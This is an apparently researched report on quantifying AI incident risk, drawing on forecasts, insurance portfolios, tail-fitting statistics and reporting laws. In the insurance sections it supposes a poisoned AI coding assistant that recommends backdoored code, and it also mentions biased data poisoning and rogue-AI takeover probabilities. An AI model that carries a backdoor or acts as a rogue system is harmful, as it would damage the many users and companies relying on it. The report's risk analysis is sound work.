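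The 24 probabilities also cannot be added to find the chance of at least one catastrophe. Eighteen of them were at least 10% under business as usual. If 18 risks of exactly 10% were independent, that chance would be 85%. If all 24 described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined chance, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. Their categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to two of them.

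The 95% intervals show how much the average would vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk, and then rate the risks they work on, may be more worried than other experts. Participants in an earlier tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe, so most of the difference could come from the definition.

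### Forecasts by size of disaster

We can trace part of the curve from forecasting sites' questions about disasters of different sizes. Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, has several. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* and *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* cover smaller disasters, and *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* covers a much larger one.

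| Disaster | Deadline | Chance | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion, from a malfunction (Metaculus) | before 2032 | 80% | 136 |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion (Manifold) | 2030 | 71% | 71 |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, from a malfunction (Metaculus) | before 2032 | 25% | 37 |
| 1,000 deaths blamed on AI (Manifold) | end of 2035 | 73% | 6 |
| 1 million deaths from rogue AI (Manifold) | 2030 | 3% | 8 |
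| More than 5% of humanity within three months (Manifold) | before 2030 | 5% | 7 |

No single curve fits these rows. The last two seem to imply that 400 million deaths are more likely than 1 million. The definitions explain some of this, since the question about rogue AI excludes harm that the operators could reasonably have predicted. With only seven or eight traders, one person's bet can also move the price a lot. *The curve of AI death* adds that markets on extinction work more like opinion polls, because anyone who bets correctly on extinction will not be alive to collect.

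A market that divides one question into bands of size avoids the inconsistency. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* covers the harm in any three-day period up to 2027. It had 64% on fewer than 100 deaths or less than $100 million of damage, and 5% on more than 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. The site displayed an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. At least 96% of that figure comes from the top band, which has no upper limit, so deaths in that band would have to average about 2.7 million. The market had only three traders, so it is mainly useful for showing how an average can depend on an unstated assumption about the largest disasters.

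Combining forecasts raises the same problem as combining curves. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published six members' estimates of the chance that AI leads to a possible precursor of existential catastrophe. They ranged from 1% to 40%. The group's combined figure of 9.7% matches the geometric mean of the odds. The plain average, which gives low estimates less influence, is 17.3%.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

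Estimates of this kind now feature in public debate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and compares warnings about AI to an aircraft maker announcing a one-in-ten chance that its next planes end in catastrophe. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because aircraft makers can base their estimates on many flights and crashes.

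Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgment, and that all three fail for extinction from AI. They contrast this with asteroids, where astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones because the same physics governs both. Grilo's estimates depend on small and large AI disasters also sharing a mechanism, which nobody has shown.

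Without past cases or theory, forecasts of AI disasters depend on personal judgment, and they vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median estimate among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

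A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate, because exaggerating small risks barely affects ordinary scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two predict different events, it would take about 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule to be 95% sure that the better one scores higher. Their example somewhat overstates the difficulty. If both predicted the same events, luck on ordinary questions would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, though that is still far more than anyone makes about rare disasters.

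They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it, and the same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, so a cautious forecaster has a reason to round up. They add that justification matters as much as accuracy for a government, because it should not restrict people's freedom based on a number that nobody can explain. They accept such forecasts as academic work and as an aid to private decisions.

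Saeri and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their survey, pointing out that many risk frameworks, such as those for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. But they describe their figures as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, which makes it hard to apply a limit designed for engineering estimates. The survey is better evidence that many specialists consider catastrophe a serious possibility than that its probability exceeds any particular limit.

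Narayanan and Kapoor's objections also apply to low estimates. Grilo's 0.004% has no better reference class than his correspondent's 6%, and a government that relied on the lower figure to dismiss the risk would find that decision just as hard to justify.

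## When a range or a bound should replace one estimate: insuring AI failures

Insurers have to decide now what their policies cover, even though forecasters disagree about AI disasters. In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re published a hypothetical portfolio of cyber policies in which one kind of loss has a known average and another has no usable probability.

The insurer in the example sells 10,000 policies to mid-sized companies at $15,000 a year, which brings in $150 million. Each policy pays at most $2 million. About 2% of the clients have a contained incident each year, such as ransomware on a single network, at an average cost of $250,000. The insurer therefore expects 200 claims and $50 million of losses, and it can check both figures against its own records.

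However, 4,000 of the clients use the same AI coding assistant. Suppose an attacker poisons the model behind it, so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event, so nobody can estimate its frequency from claims. The insurer can still calculate its maximum payout, which is 4,000 times $2 million, or $8 billion, 53 times its yearly premium.

Gen Re recommends dealing with this loss in the contract instead of the price. One way to do this is with a sub-limit, a lower limit for one type of loss within a policy, which lets the insurer bound its loss without estimating a probability. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for an event that spreads through shared software, the poisoned assistant costs the insurer no more than $400 million, or 267% of its premium. If the insurer doesn't know which clients share which suppliers, it has to assume that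 one event could reach all 10,000 clients, and the bound rises to $1 billion.

The bound depends on a court upholding the wording, and two such events in one year could cost the insurer twice as much unless the contract also sets a yearly limit. The sub-limit caps only the insurer's loss. If the clients lost $8 billion, they would bear $7.6 billion of it.

Gen Re has an interest in this advice because a reinsurer pays part of its client insurers' losses. Most cyber reinsurers take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and losses, and many stop paying once their losses reach about 300% of the premium they received. If Gen Re's imaginary insurer passed on half its business under such a cap, the reinsurer would pay at most $225 million. Ordinary losses plus a $400 million event already reach that cap, so the reinsurer would pay the same amount with or without the sub-limit. In this example,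 the sub-limit mainly protects the insurer, which would otherwise owe about $7.8 billion. Reinsurers without such a cap would benefit much more.

### A maximum that exists only in the model

A maximum is useful if a contract or a physical limit enforces it. The model in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) has a maximum enforced by neither. In the paper's example, criminals poison a selection system's data so that it favours men over women. The analyst gives every input a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. There are one to ten attempted attacks a year, and each successful one costs up to $8,000 in lost productivity and up to $14,000 in fines and judgments. No simulated year can therefore produce a loss above $220,000, the total if all ten attacks succeed at the highest cost.

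Enríquez ran 1,000 simulations and got an average yearly loss of $55,884. He found the results unstable near both ends, so he discarded the lowest 10% and the highest 10%. He then took the 95th percentile of what remained, $81,589, and called it the worst annual loss. But the 95th percentile of the middle 80% is only the 86th percentile of the full set, so about one in seven simulated years had a loss above $81,589.

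He presents the example as a simple illustration, and fixed ranges are a reasonable way to describe routine costs. But they cannot measure a tail, because the analyst has removed it twice, first by setting maximum input values and then by trimming the output. A reader who sees only the $81,589 figure cannot tell that the tail was removed.

### When one number is not enough

The opening example, with 100 incidents a year, shows how to tell whether a single estimate is enough. Suppose a compensation fund covers these incidents and can pay up to $1 billion for each. Its managers will accept an incident that exceeds this limit no more than once in five years, so the chance that any one incident exceeds it must be at most 1 in 500.

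A single estimate is misleading if the curves that pass testing lead to different decisions. The return period for a $1 billion loss is 20 years under the lognormal, which makes the fund safe enough, but only two years under the power law, which is too short. A record of 100 incidents is too small to show which curve is right, so an analyst who reported only one estimate would be making the managers' decision for them. One estimate would be enough if the managers were willing to accept a loss above $1 billion every year, because the fund would then be safe enough under both curves.

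The choice also depends on how far the loss size in question lies beyond the data. Multiplying the number of recorded incidents by the estimated chance of exceeding that size gives the expected number of such losses in the record. For 100 incidents and a size of $1 billion, this is 0.5 under the power law and 0.05 under the lognormal. The record probably contains no loss that large, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the assumed curve. The two curves also disagree more about larger losses. The power law's exceedance probability is 2.3 times the lognormal's at $100 million and 81 times at $10 billion.

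An analyst can test how much an average depends on the cap by raising the cap tenfold. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds a fifth to the lognormal's capped mean but more than triples the power law's. If the fund stops paying at $1 billion, its average payment is between $4 million and $10 million, which is a usable range. If the fund has no limit, or if its managers want to know the harm to everyone affected, they need a separate average for each plausible cap.

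The last danger is a single failure that hits many companies at once, which the severity curve doesn't show. If 4,000 companies share one coding assistant and each loses $250,000, the total is $1 billion. Each company's loss would be ordinary, since about a third of the incidents in the opening example cost at least $250,000. The 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 figures both leave out this kind of event because they describe incidents recorded one at a time.

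### How one AI failure can hit many companies

Correlation between failures can change the worst year without changing the average. Suppose each of the 4,000 clients has a 1% chance each year of losing $2 million through the assistant. The expected annual loss is $80 million whether the failures are independent or all happen together. If they are independent, the insurer will almost always have between 20 and 60 claims a year. If they happen together, it will usually have none, but it has a 1% chance each year of paying $8 billion. Years without a claim would be weak evidence against that risk.

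*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), describes several ways such losses could arise. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services agents run on. A vulnerability common to many models could affect agents from several suppliers at once. Large numbers of agents could also trigger each other's errors, much as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. A court ruling that expanded liability could raise losses at thousands of companies without any technical failure.

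The 80% figure probably overstates how many companies would fail together. As Trout and colleagues point out, each supplier runs several families of models, and most application developers keep a backup with another supplier. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but it does little for a company that has already installed code with a backdoor in it.

They also see signs that the tail is getting heavier. Their index of incidents grew by roughly 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350%, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. But over a similar period, the most serious cases went from a chatbot inventing a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. A few prominent cases can't establish a change in the tail, and the researchers admit that their index is noisy. Many of them work for insurers or brokers, and the lead author's company insures AI agents, so they have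 a commercial reason to present the risk as serious but manageable.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no public product that covers the combined losses of many insurers from one model's failure. They argue that such a failure violates three of the usual conditions for insurance: the losses are not independent, they have no maximum as the number of users grows, and a premium that covered the worst case would be more than clients would pay. They see the lack of independence and the unaffordable premium as the main obstacles. Gen Re's $8 billion limits only what one insurer pays, so it is compatible with the losses of all users having no maximum.

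Gen Re considers the chance of its poisoning event impossible to estimate, while Leung and colleagues think the chance of a model failure can be partly assessed from suppliers' published incident histories. Both could be right, since suppliers have had many outages but no insurer has recorded a claim from a poisoned model of this kind.

Trout and colleagues say that, for now, insurers mostly respond by excluding failures of model suppliers or by keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. They call these tools blunt but effective and want insurers to move beyond them, because exclusions leave clients without cover when they need it most.

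### What to report instead

For losses from single incidents, the simplest alternative to one estimate is a table of results for each curve, threshold and cap. The next table gives these results for the opening example. Its last row shows the result if the analyst refits the power law to losses above $10 million and gets a tail index of 0.86, as a very large sample from the lognormal would give. That row uses the lognormal below $10 million.

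| Curve | Threshold | Return period of a $1 billion loss | Mean, $1 billion cap | Mean, $10 billion cap | Mean, $1 trillion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | none | 20 years | $4.0 million | $4.8 million | $5.0 million |
| Power law, index 0.5 | $100,000 | 2 years | $10 million | $32 million | $316 million |
| Power law, index 0.86 | $10 million | 10 years | $4.4 million | $6.9 million | $15 million |

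Changing the threshold alone moves the power law's return period from two years to ten. A dataset of 100 incidents has only about five losses above $10 million, so the index of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.4. That is too uncertain for the estimate from the higher threshold to count as a correction of the estimate from the lower one.

For shared failures, the report should name the event and count who is exposed to it. These entries use Gen Re's portfolio.

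| Shared failure | Clients hit | Loss per client | Insurer pays | With a $100,000 sub-limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned coding assistant, ordinary losses | 4,000 | $250,000 | $1 billion | $400 million |
| Poisoned coding assistant, full policy limits | 4,000 | $2 million | $8 billion | $400 million |
| Unknown shared supplier, full policy limits | 10,000 | $2 million | $20 billion | $1 billion |

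The highest figures are bounds, not forecasts. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) makes this point about AI subscriptions with usage caps. The supplier's total cost cannot exceed the sum of all the caps, but that sum is a loose bound because few users reach their cap at the same time. Likewise, the $20 billion bound is 400 times the ordinary losses the insurer expects in a year. A shared failure brings the actual loss closer to the bound because individual losses are no longer independent.

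Trout and colleagues recommend that each catastrophe scenario define the event, explain how losses spread from one company to another, estimate the largest probable loss and show how much of an insurer's capital it would use. They also ask for the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. Estimating those losses requires the probability that is missing here, so an analyst who includes such a figure should label it as judgment.

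Judgment sometimes produces good estimates. According to Trout and colleagues, early insurers of nuclear power estimated about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers inspected plants and employed engineers, which may explain their success. But the two estimates differed by a factor of 50, and a reader at the time had no long record of accidents to check them against.

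### Bounds that assume little about the tail

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, offer a middle way between fitting a curve and relying on a contract limit. They assume only that the probability density above the threshold is convex, which means that it falls more and more slowly and has no bumps. The exponential, the lognormal and the power law all have this shape far enough out. The method considers every convex tail that joins smoothly onto the data and reports the one that gives the worst result.

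For the chance of exceeding a size well above the threshold, the worst case has a simple form:

worst-case chance = β − η²/(2ν)

Here β is the chance of exceeding the threshold, η is the density at the threshold, and ν is how steeply the density falls there. In the worst case, the density drops to almost zero as quickly as its slope at the threshold allows, and the remaining probability spreads thinly over enormous losses.

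In the opening example, the threshold is $10 million and β is 5%. The worst-case chance is 4.2% using the power law and 3.8% using the lognormal, so the choice between them hardly matters. This bound is the same for every loss above about $17 million. It is informative near the threshold but nearly useless at $1 billion, where it is eight times the power law's estimate and almost 80 times the lognormal's. Without an assumed curve, data on losses around $10 million do little to narrow the estimated chance of a $1 billion loss.

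Lam and Mottet tested the method on samples of 200 values from a lognormal, estimating the chance that a value falls in various intervals beyond most of the data. The usual 95% confidence intervals from a generalized Pareto fit contained the true chance in only 37% to 62% of samples, depending on the interval. The worst-case bounds covered it in 94% to 100% of samples, but on average they were about five times the true chance for the nearest interval and 660 times for the farthest.

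Lam and Mottet also applied their worst-case method to 2,156 Danish fires. An insurer wanted the expected payment per fire on a contract covering losses between 50 million and 200 million kroner, but only seven fires had cost more than 50 million. The upper end of the interval from the fitted curve was 0.23 million kroner, and the worst-case bound was 1.99 million. They recommend the fitted curve to someone who needs only the order of magnitude, and the bound to someone who needs a guarantee.

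*A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (Bai, Lam and Zhang, 2023) shows that if the assumed shape and the estimates taken from the data are all correct with 95% confidence, the bound is too. An analyst can tighten the bound by adding facts about the tail, such as the share of losses in a certain range. Adding an average would also tighten it, but that assumes the mean is finite, which is often disputed.

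Other methods start from a fitted model and estimate how wrong it could be. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) calculates the worst case over all distributions within a chosen distance of the standard fit, and gives examples where that fit greatly underestimates extreme losses. *Robust bounds in multivariate extremes* (Engelke and Ivanovs, 2016) applies a similar approach to the dependence between several losses, which is relevant to shared AI failures. In both cases, the analyst has to choose how far the alternatives can be from the fitted model.

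None of these methods accounts for losses from a separate process that isn't represented in the data. If the distribution of AI disaster sizes had a second peak at very large sizes, as some of the forecasters in the previous section believe, the density would not be convex and Lam and Mottet's bound could be too low.

### A model layout

The next table combines these parts. The entries for single incidents come from the compensation fund, and those for shared failures come from Gen Re's portfolio.

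| Part of the report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept a single loss above $1 billion no more than once in five years |
| Data | 100 incidents in one year, five above $10 million, none above $1 billion |
| Curves rejected | Exponential, which cannot match both the median and the largest 5% |
| Curves kept | Return period of 20 years (lognormal), or 2 to 10 years (power law, depending on the threshold) |
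| Average loss | $4.8 million to $32 million with a $10 billion cap; no uncapped figure |
| Worst case for one incident | About 4% chance of exceeding $1 billion, if the density is convex above $10 million |
| Shared failure | Poisoned coding assistant, 4,000 of 10,000 clients exposed, no probability given |
| Bound on payments | $8 billion under the policy limits, $400 million with the sub-limit |
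| Gaps | Losses that clients bear themselves; suppliers missing from the map |

The decision comes first because it determines which differences matter. A range of two to 20 years is too wide for the fund, but would be narrow enough for managers who only wanted to know whether to expect a $1 billion loss in the next century.

### Deciding with a range

Managers can often act on a range of estimates. Suppose an insurer covers each of the 100 yearly incidents in the opening example up to $10 million. Its expected payments are $112 million a year under the lognormal and $98 million under the power law. A total premium of $150 million exceeds both amounts, so the insurer can sell this policy without knowing which curve is right.

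With a limit of $10 billion per incident, expected payments are $480 million under the lognormal and $3.2 billion under the power law. A premium of $1 billion would be very profitable under the lognormal but ruinous under the power law. The insurer could charge more than $3.2 billion, but few clients would pay that if they believed the lognormal. It could instead lower the limit to $1 billion per incident, where a $1 billion premium would just cover expected payments under the power law. The range therefore helps the insurer decide how much cover to offer.

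An insurer with no estimate of an event's probability can still calculate how likely the event would have to be to change its decision. In Gen Re's portfolio, $100 million of premium remains after ordinary losses. If the insurer pays full limits for the poisoned assistant, the expected loss equals that $100 million when the event's yearly probability is 1.25%. With the sub-limit, the probability would have to reach 25%.

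Nobody has good grounds to be confident that the chance is below one in 80, but the view that it is below one in four is much easier to defend because no insurer has recorded such an event. The sub-limit is therefore a sound choice for the insurer over a wide range of probabilities, provided the insurer has about $300 million of capital to survive the year in which the event happens. The sub-limit is less attractive to the clients, and a government worried about the total harm would gain little from it.

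### Why averaging the curves does not settle the matter

Averaging the curves instead of reporting a range gives an estimate that mostly reflects the power law. Equal weights on the exponential, the lognormal and the power law put the chance of exceeding $1 billion at about 1 in 550, and 91% of that probability comes from the power law.

The average, and therefore the compensation fund's decision, also depends on which curves are included. With the exponential, the average is 1 in 550, which at 100 incidents a year means a return period of 5.5 years, and the fund would narrowly accept that. But the exponential is already known not to fit the data and shouldn't be included. Without it, the average is 1 in 364 and the return period is 3.6 years, which the fund would reject.

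Unequal weights are better if evidence supports them, but here the evidence is weak. Suppose the file grew to 200 incidents with none above $1 billion. The chance of that is 37% under the power law and 90% under the lognormal, so an analyst who started with equal weights on the two would reduce the power law's weight from 50% to 29%. The power law would still account for 80% of the combined chance of an incident above $1 billion.

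Putting any weight on the power law makes the average loss infinite. If losses are capped at $1 trillion, a weight of only 1% raises the average from $5.0 million to about $8.1 million.

Someone who has to set a single price still needs a combined number. Averaging exceedance probabilities is a reasonable way to get one, as long as the report also shows the separate estimates and their weights. Readers can then see that the answer depends mainly on how much they believe the power law.

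### What bank regulators did

Bank regulators faced a similar problem with operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Advanced Measurement Approach let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against such losses. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing it. The committee, which sets international banking standards, objected that the models were too complex and that banks built them in too many different ways, which made their capital figures hard to compare and eroded confidence in them.

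The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) gave further reasons. During the financial crisis, the required capital had not covered some banks' losses, and internal models could not easily predict losses such as misconduct fines. Banks also have an incentive to keep their estimates low when their own models set their minimum capital. The same incentive could affect any company that reports its own AI risk, and an analyst can change an estimate greatly by changing the threshold or, as Peters and colleagues found for cyber premiums, by dropping a few large losses.

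The final standard, the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), is now part of the committee's consolidated rules. It replaced four methods with one formula, which multiplies a measure based on the bank's income by a factor based on its losses over the past ten years. Critics thought this formula was unstable and not sensitive enough to differences in risk, and preferred standardising the internal models.

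The precedent supports only part of the case for ranges and bounds. The committee concluded that banks' own models were a poor basis for a binding minimum, but it replaced them with another single number, not a range. A formula based on ten years of losses also can't account for a failure that has never happened. According to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, banks planned to keep using their models under Pillar 2, a separate part of the rules, to assess risks that past losses don't show.

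## Which data would narrow the uncertainty

Better records could rule out some of the curves that now lead to different decisions. The standard error of a tail index is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of incidents above the threshold. If the index is 1, the 95% range is about 0.6 to 1.4 with 25 incidents and about 0.9 to 1.1 with 400.

An analyst can show that the mean is finite only if the whole range for the tail index lies above 1. If the true index is 1.24, the estimate from the French police complaints, this would typically take about 100 incidents above the threshold. If it is 1.1, it would take about 465. These figures assume that losses are independent and follow a power law exactly from the threshold upwards.

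Estimating the average directly takes far more data. Under an exponential distribution, the average of 100 incidents has a standard error of 10%. Under the lognormal in the opening example, the same precision takes about 250,000 incidents, because rare, large losses make up so much of the average. An analyst who knew that the distribution was lognormal could instead estimate its two parameters and calculate the average from them, which would take only about 3,900 incidents for the same precision. Under a power law with an index of 1.24, halving the typical error of the average takes about 36 times as many incidents, compared with four times as many under an exponential.

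### How large a sample separates two curves

Ruling out an exponential tail is fairly easy. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) applied eight tests to simulated Pareto data. With a tail index of about 2.9, the tests rejected an exponential in 71% to 84% of samples of 100, and in more than 99% of samples of 500. Lighter tails, which have a higher index, are harder to distinguish from an exponential. With an index of 5, the weakest test still failed to reject an exponential in 8% of samples of 1,000. Most published indices for cyber losses are below 1.5, so 100 large incidents should be plenty.

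Heyde and Kou (2004) are more pessimistic. *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions* explains why popular methods have surprising difficulty telling power-law tails from exponential-type tails, and why a clear answer takes particularly large samples. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* reports a similar problem with stock market returns, for which standard estimators could not in general separate a power law from a stretched exponential. Much of the difference from more optimistic results probably comes from which distribution is compared with the power law, since a stretched exponential, unlike a plain exponential, can imitate a power law.

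The lognormal is even harder to tell from a power law, and Clauset and colleagues doubt that any test could do so without an extremely large data set. In their simulations, though, the likelihood ratio test chose the wrong curve in just a few samples per thousand when they accepted only statistically significant results. With a small sample, the test is therefore usually inconclusive rather than wrong.

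An analyst who also has to find the threshold needs more data. In a deliberately difficult test, Clauset and colleagues got good results with about 1,000 or more observations above the threshold. The terrorism record comes close, with 994 attacks. The insurance claims behind the $200 billion cyber estimate contained just over 150 events of all sizes.

### Why the largest incidents matter most

In the opening example, 1,000 fully recorded incidents would include on average five above $1 billion under the power law and 0.5 under the lognormal. An analyst who chooses the power law if there are at least two such incidents, and otherwise the lognormal, will be wrong 4% of the time if the power law is true and 9% of the time if the lognormal is true.

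Smaller incidents can show which curve better describes losses around $1 million, but they can't establish the shape of the tail. About 206 of the 1,000 incidents would exceed $1 million under the lognormal and 158 under the power law, a gap much larger than chance would explain. But losses could follow the lognormal up to $10 million and the power law beyond, in which case no number of small incidents would reveal the heavy tail.

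A register limited to incidents above $10 million would hold 50 of the 1,000, including every one above $1 billion. It would give the same evidence about the far tail with a twentieth of the reports, as long as it was complete. If companies hid half of the billion-dollar losses, the analyst would miss a true power law 29% of the time instead of 4%.

### What to record first

The next table ranks six improvements for someone who wants to estimate total harm. An insurer would move shared causes up to second, because one failure that affects many clients can cost the insurer more than all its ordinary claims combined.

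| Improvement | What it would help to settle | What it could not fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every incident above a fixed size | How often very large losses happen | Older incidents may not represent newer systems |
| 2. Losses in dollars or deaths, with a range | The tail index and the capped mean | Harms with no natural unit, such as lost rights |
| 3. Exposure, or how much people use the systems | Whether harm grows because of more use or more dangerous use | The shape of the tail |
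| 4. Shared causes and suppliers | The size of events with many victims | Dependencies that nobody has noticed |
| 5. Near misses | How often safeguards almost fail | How large the harm would have been |
| 6. Later revisions of losses | Errors in early estimates | Incidents that nobody reported |

It is hard to check whether incident records are complete using a single source. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how aviation uses several. One study estimated that the US aviation regulator's records included 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed.

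Overlap between sources also shows roughly how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose companies report 40 incidents above $10 million, insurers report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The companies reported two-thirds of the incidents that insurers reported. If they also reported two-thirds of the incidents that insurers didn't report, there were 60 in total, and ten are on neither list. The number missing is higher than ten if notorious incidents tend to appear on both lists.

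Exact losses matter less than one might expect. The next table shows how many incidents recorded only by level on a scale would estimate the tail index as precisely as 100 exact losses. It assumes that losses follow a power law and that the scale's levels continue upwards, with no open-ended top level.

| Width of each interval | Tail index 0.5 | Tail index 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold ($10 million to $20 million) | 101 | 104 |
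| Tenfold ($10 million to $100 million) | 112 | 153 |
| Hundredfold ($10 million to $1 billion) | 153 | 462 |

Tenfold intervals would therefore be a large improvement on the hundredfold ones in the AI incident scale described earlier, and most companies could probably place a loss within them. Choosing a curve would still be difficult. In *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, Virkar and Clauset (2012) found that a lognormal can imitate a power law over a wide range of sample sizes when the data are grouped into intervals.

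The number of incidents to expect depends on exposure, meaning how much people use AI systems, even if the sizes of incidents follow the same curve. One estimate cited earlier put the growth in use of AI agents at about 350% a year. If that continued for two years and the number of incidents per use stayed the same, an incident expected once every 20 years would come to be expected once a year. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents mixes exposure with the harm per use and the tendency to report it. Developers know how much people use their systems, but they seldom publish these data in enough detail.

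If a register stored each victim's loss separately, with a code for the common cause, analysts could count the same losses both by victim and by event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of xAI's Grok, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while all of them together would rate 4 or 5. Whether to count one incident or many is an unsolved problem listed in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), and such a register could avoid the choice.

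Near misses are the only item in the ranking that can provide evidence about a kind of disaster before it happens. Gomez and colleagues examined a case in which researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm had a severity of 2 or 3, but a criminal who found the database first might have caused harm with a severity of 4 or 5.

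Any grade based on the harm a near miss could have caused is a guess, so near misses should stay out of the data used to fit a severity curve. They are more useful for estimating how often disasters happen. If there are 200 near misses a year and each has a 1% chance of becoming a disaster, there will be two disasters a year on average. The 1% would have to be estimated from tests of the safeguards or from cases in which they failed.

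Revisions come last because they improve only the data on incidents already on record, but they can still change a conclusion. The final cost of a large incident may take years to emerge. Merck's dispute with its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack ended only in January 2024. If final losses were proportional to first estimates raised to the power 1.2, large losses would grow by a larger factor than small ones, and a tail index of 1.2 in the first reports would become 1.0 in the final figures. The mean would then be infinite, although the first reports had implied a finite one.

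### Changing systems and new kinds of event

Waiting for more data helps only while the process that produces the incidents stays the same. A register that received 30 incidents above its threshold each year would have 60 after two years, and an estimated index of 1 would then have a range of 0.75 to 1.25. After ten years, the range would narrow to 0.89 to 1.11, but only if the newest systems failed in the same way as the oldest. The analyst could check this by comparing early and late incidents, though each half would give a less precise index than the whole.

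A longer register would also do little to narrow the uncertainty about the chance of a takeover by an AI system. If *n* incidents include no takeover, an analyst can be 95% confident only that takeovers make up less than about 3/*n* of incidents. Ruling out the share of 1 in 100,000 used earlier would require 300,000 incidents without a takeover, which would take 500 years to record at the AI Incident Database's recent rate.

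### What reporting laws would capture

No current reporting law was designed to estimate a tail. The next table lists what triggers a report under each set of rules, based mainly on the accounts by Gomez and colleagues and by Sidhu and colleagues. The last row covers failures of financial companies' computer systems, whether or not AI is involved.

| Rules | Harm that triggers a report | Deadline |
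|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; some violations of rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage); deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
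| EU financial sector rules (DORA) | Measured by several tests, including losses above €100,000 and more than 100,000 clients affected | Not compared here |

The EU AI Act requires a report of any death linked to a high-risk system, so the record of deaths could be complete from one death upwards. For property damage, the Act sets no minimum in euros, so each company has to judge what is "serious". The chance of a report would probably rise gradually with the size of the loss, which makes a tail look heavier than it is. A purely financial loss might not count. Companies also have a reason to deny that AI was the cause, since a report can lead to an investigation.

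This system will not produce much data for some time. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that the two kinds of report go to different authorities, and that the Act does not require anyone to combine or publish them.

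SB 53's $1 billion threshold is also the size that best separates the two curves in the opening example. But if 100 incidents a year followed the power law, California would receive one report every two years on average, and would need about 50 years to collect the 25 reports required for even a rough estimate of the tail index. The law also covers only a handful of developers, so an absence of reports would be weak evidence about AI incidents in general. A report shows that the harm passed the threshold, but an analyst would also need an estimate of its size.

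A high threshold also distorts the data, because a company that expects legal trouble may prefer an estimate of $950 million to one of $1.05 billion. An analyst can reduce this effect by starting the fit well above the legal threshold, but this excludes some incidents. The lack of a rule for combining related harms is a bigger problem. A developer that assessed each client's loss from Gen Re's poisoned coding assistant separately could conclude it had nothing to report, although the total would be $8 billion.

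Other US states are following California. From 2027, New York's RAISE Act will use SB 53's definition, and Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Such short deadlines help with emergencies but produce early loss estimates, so a useful register would require updated estimates after a year or two.

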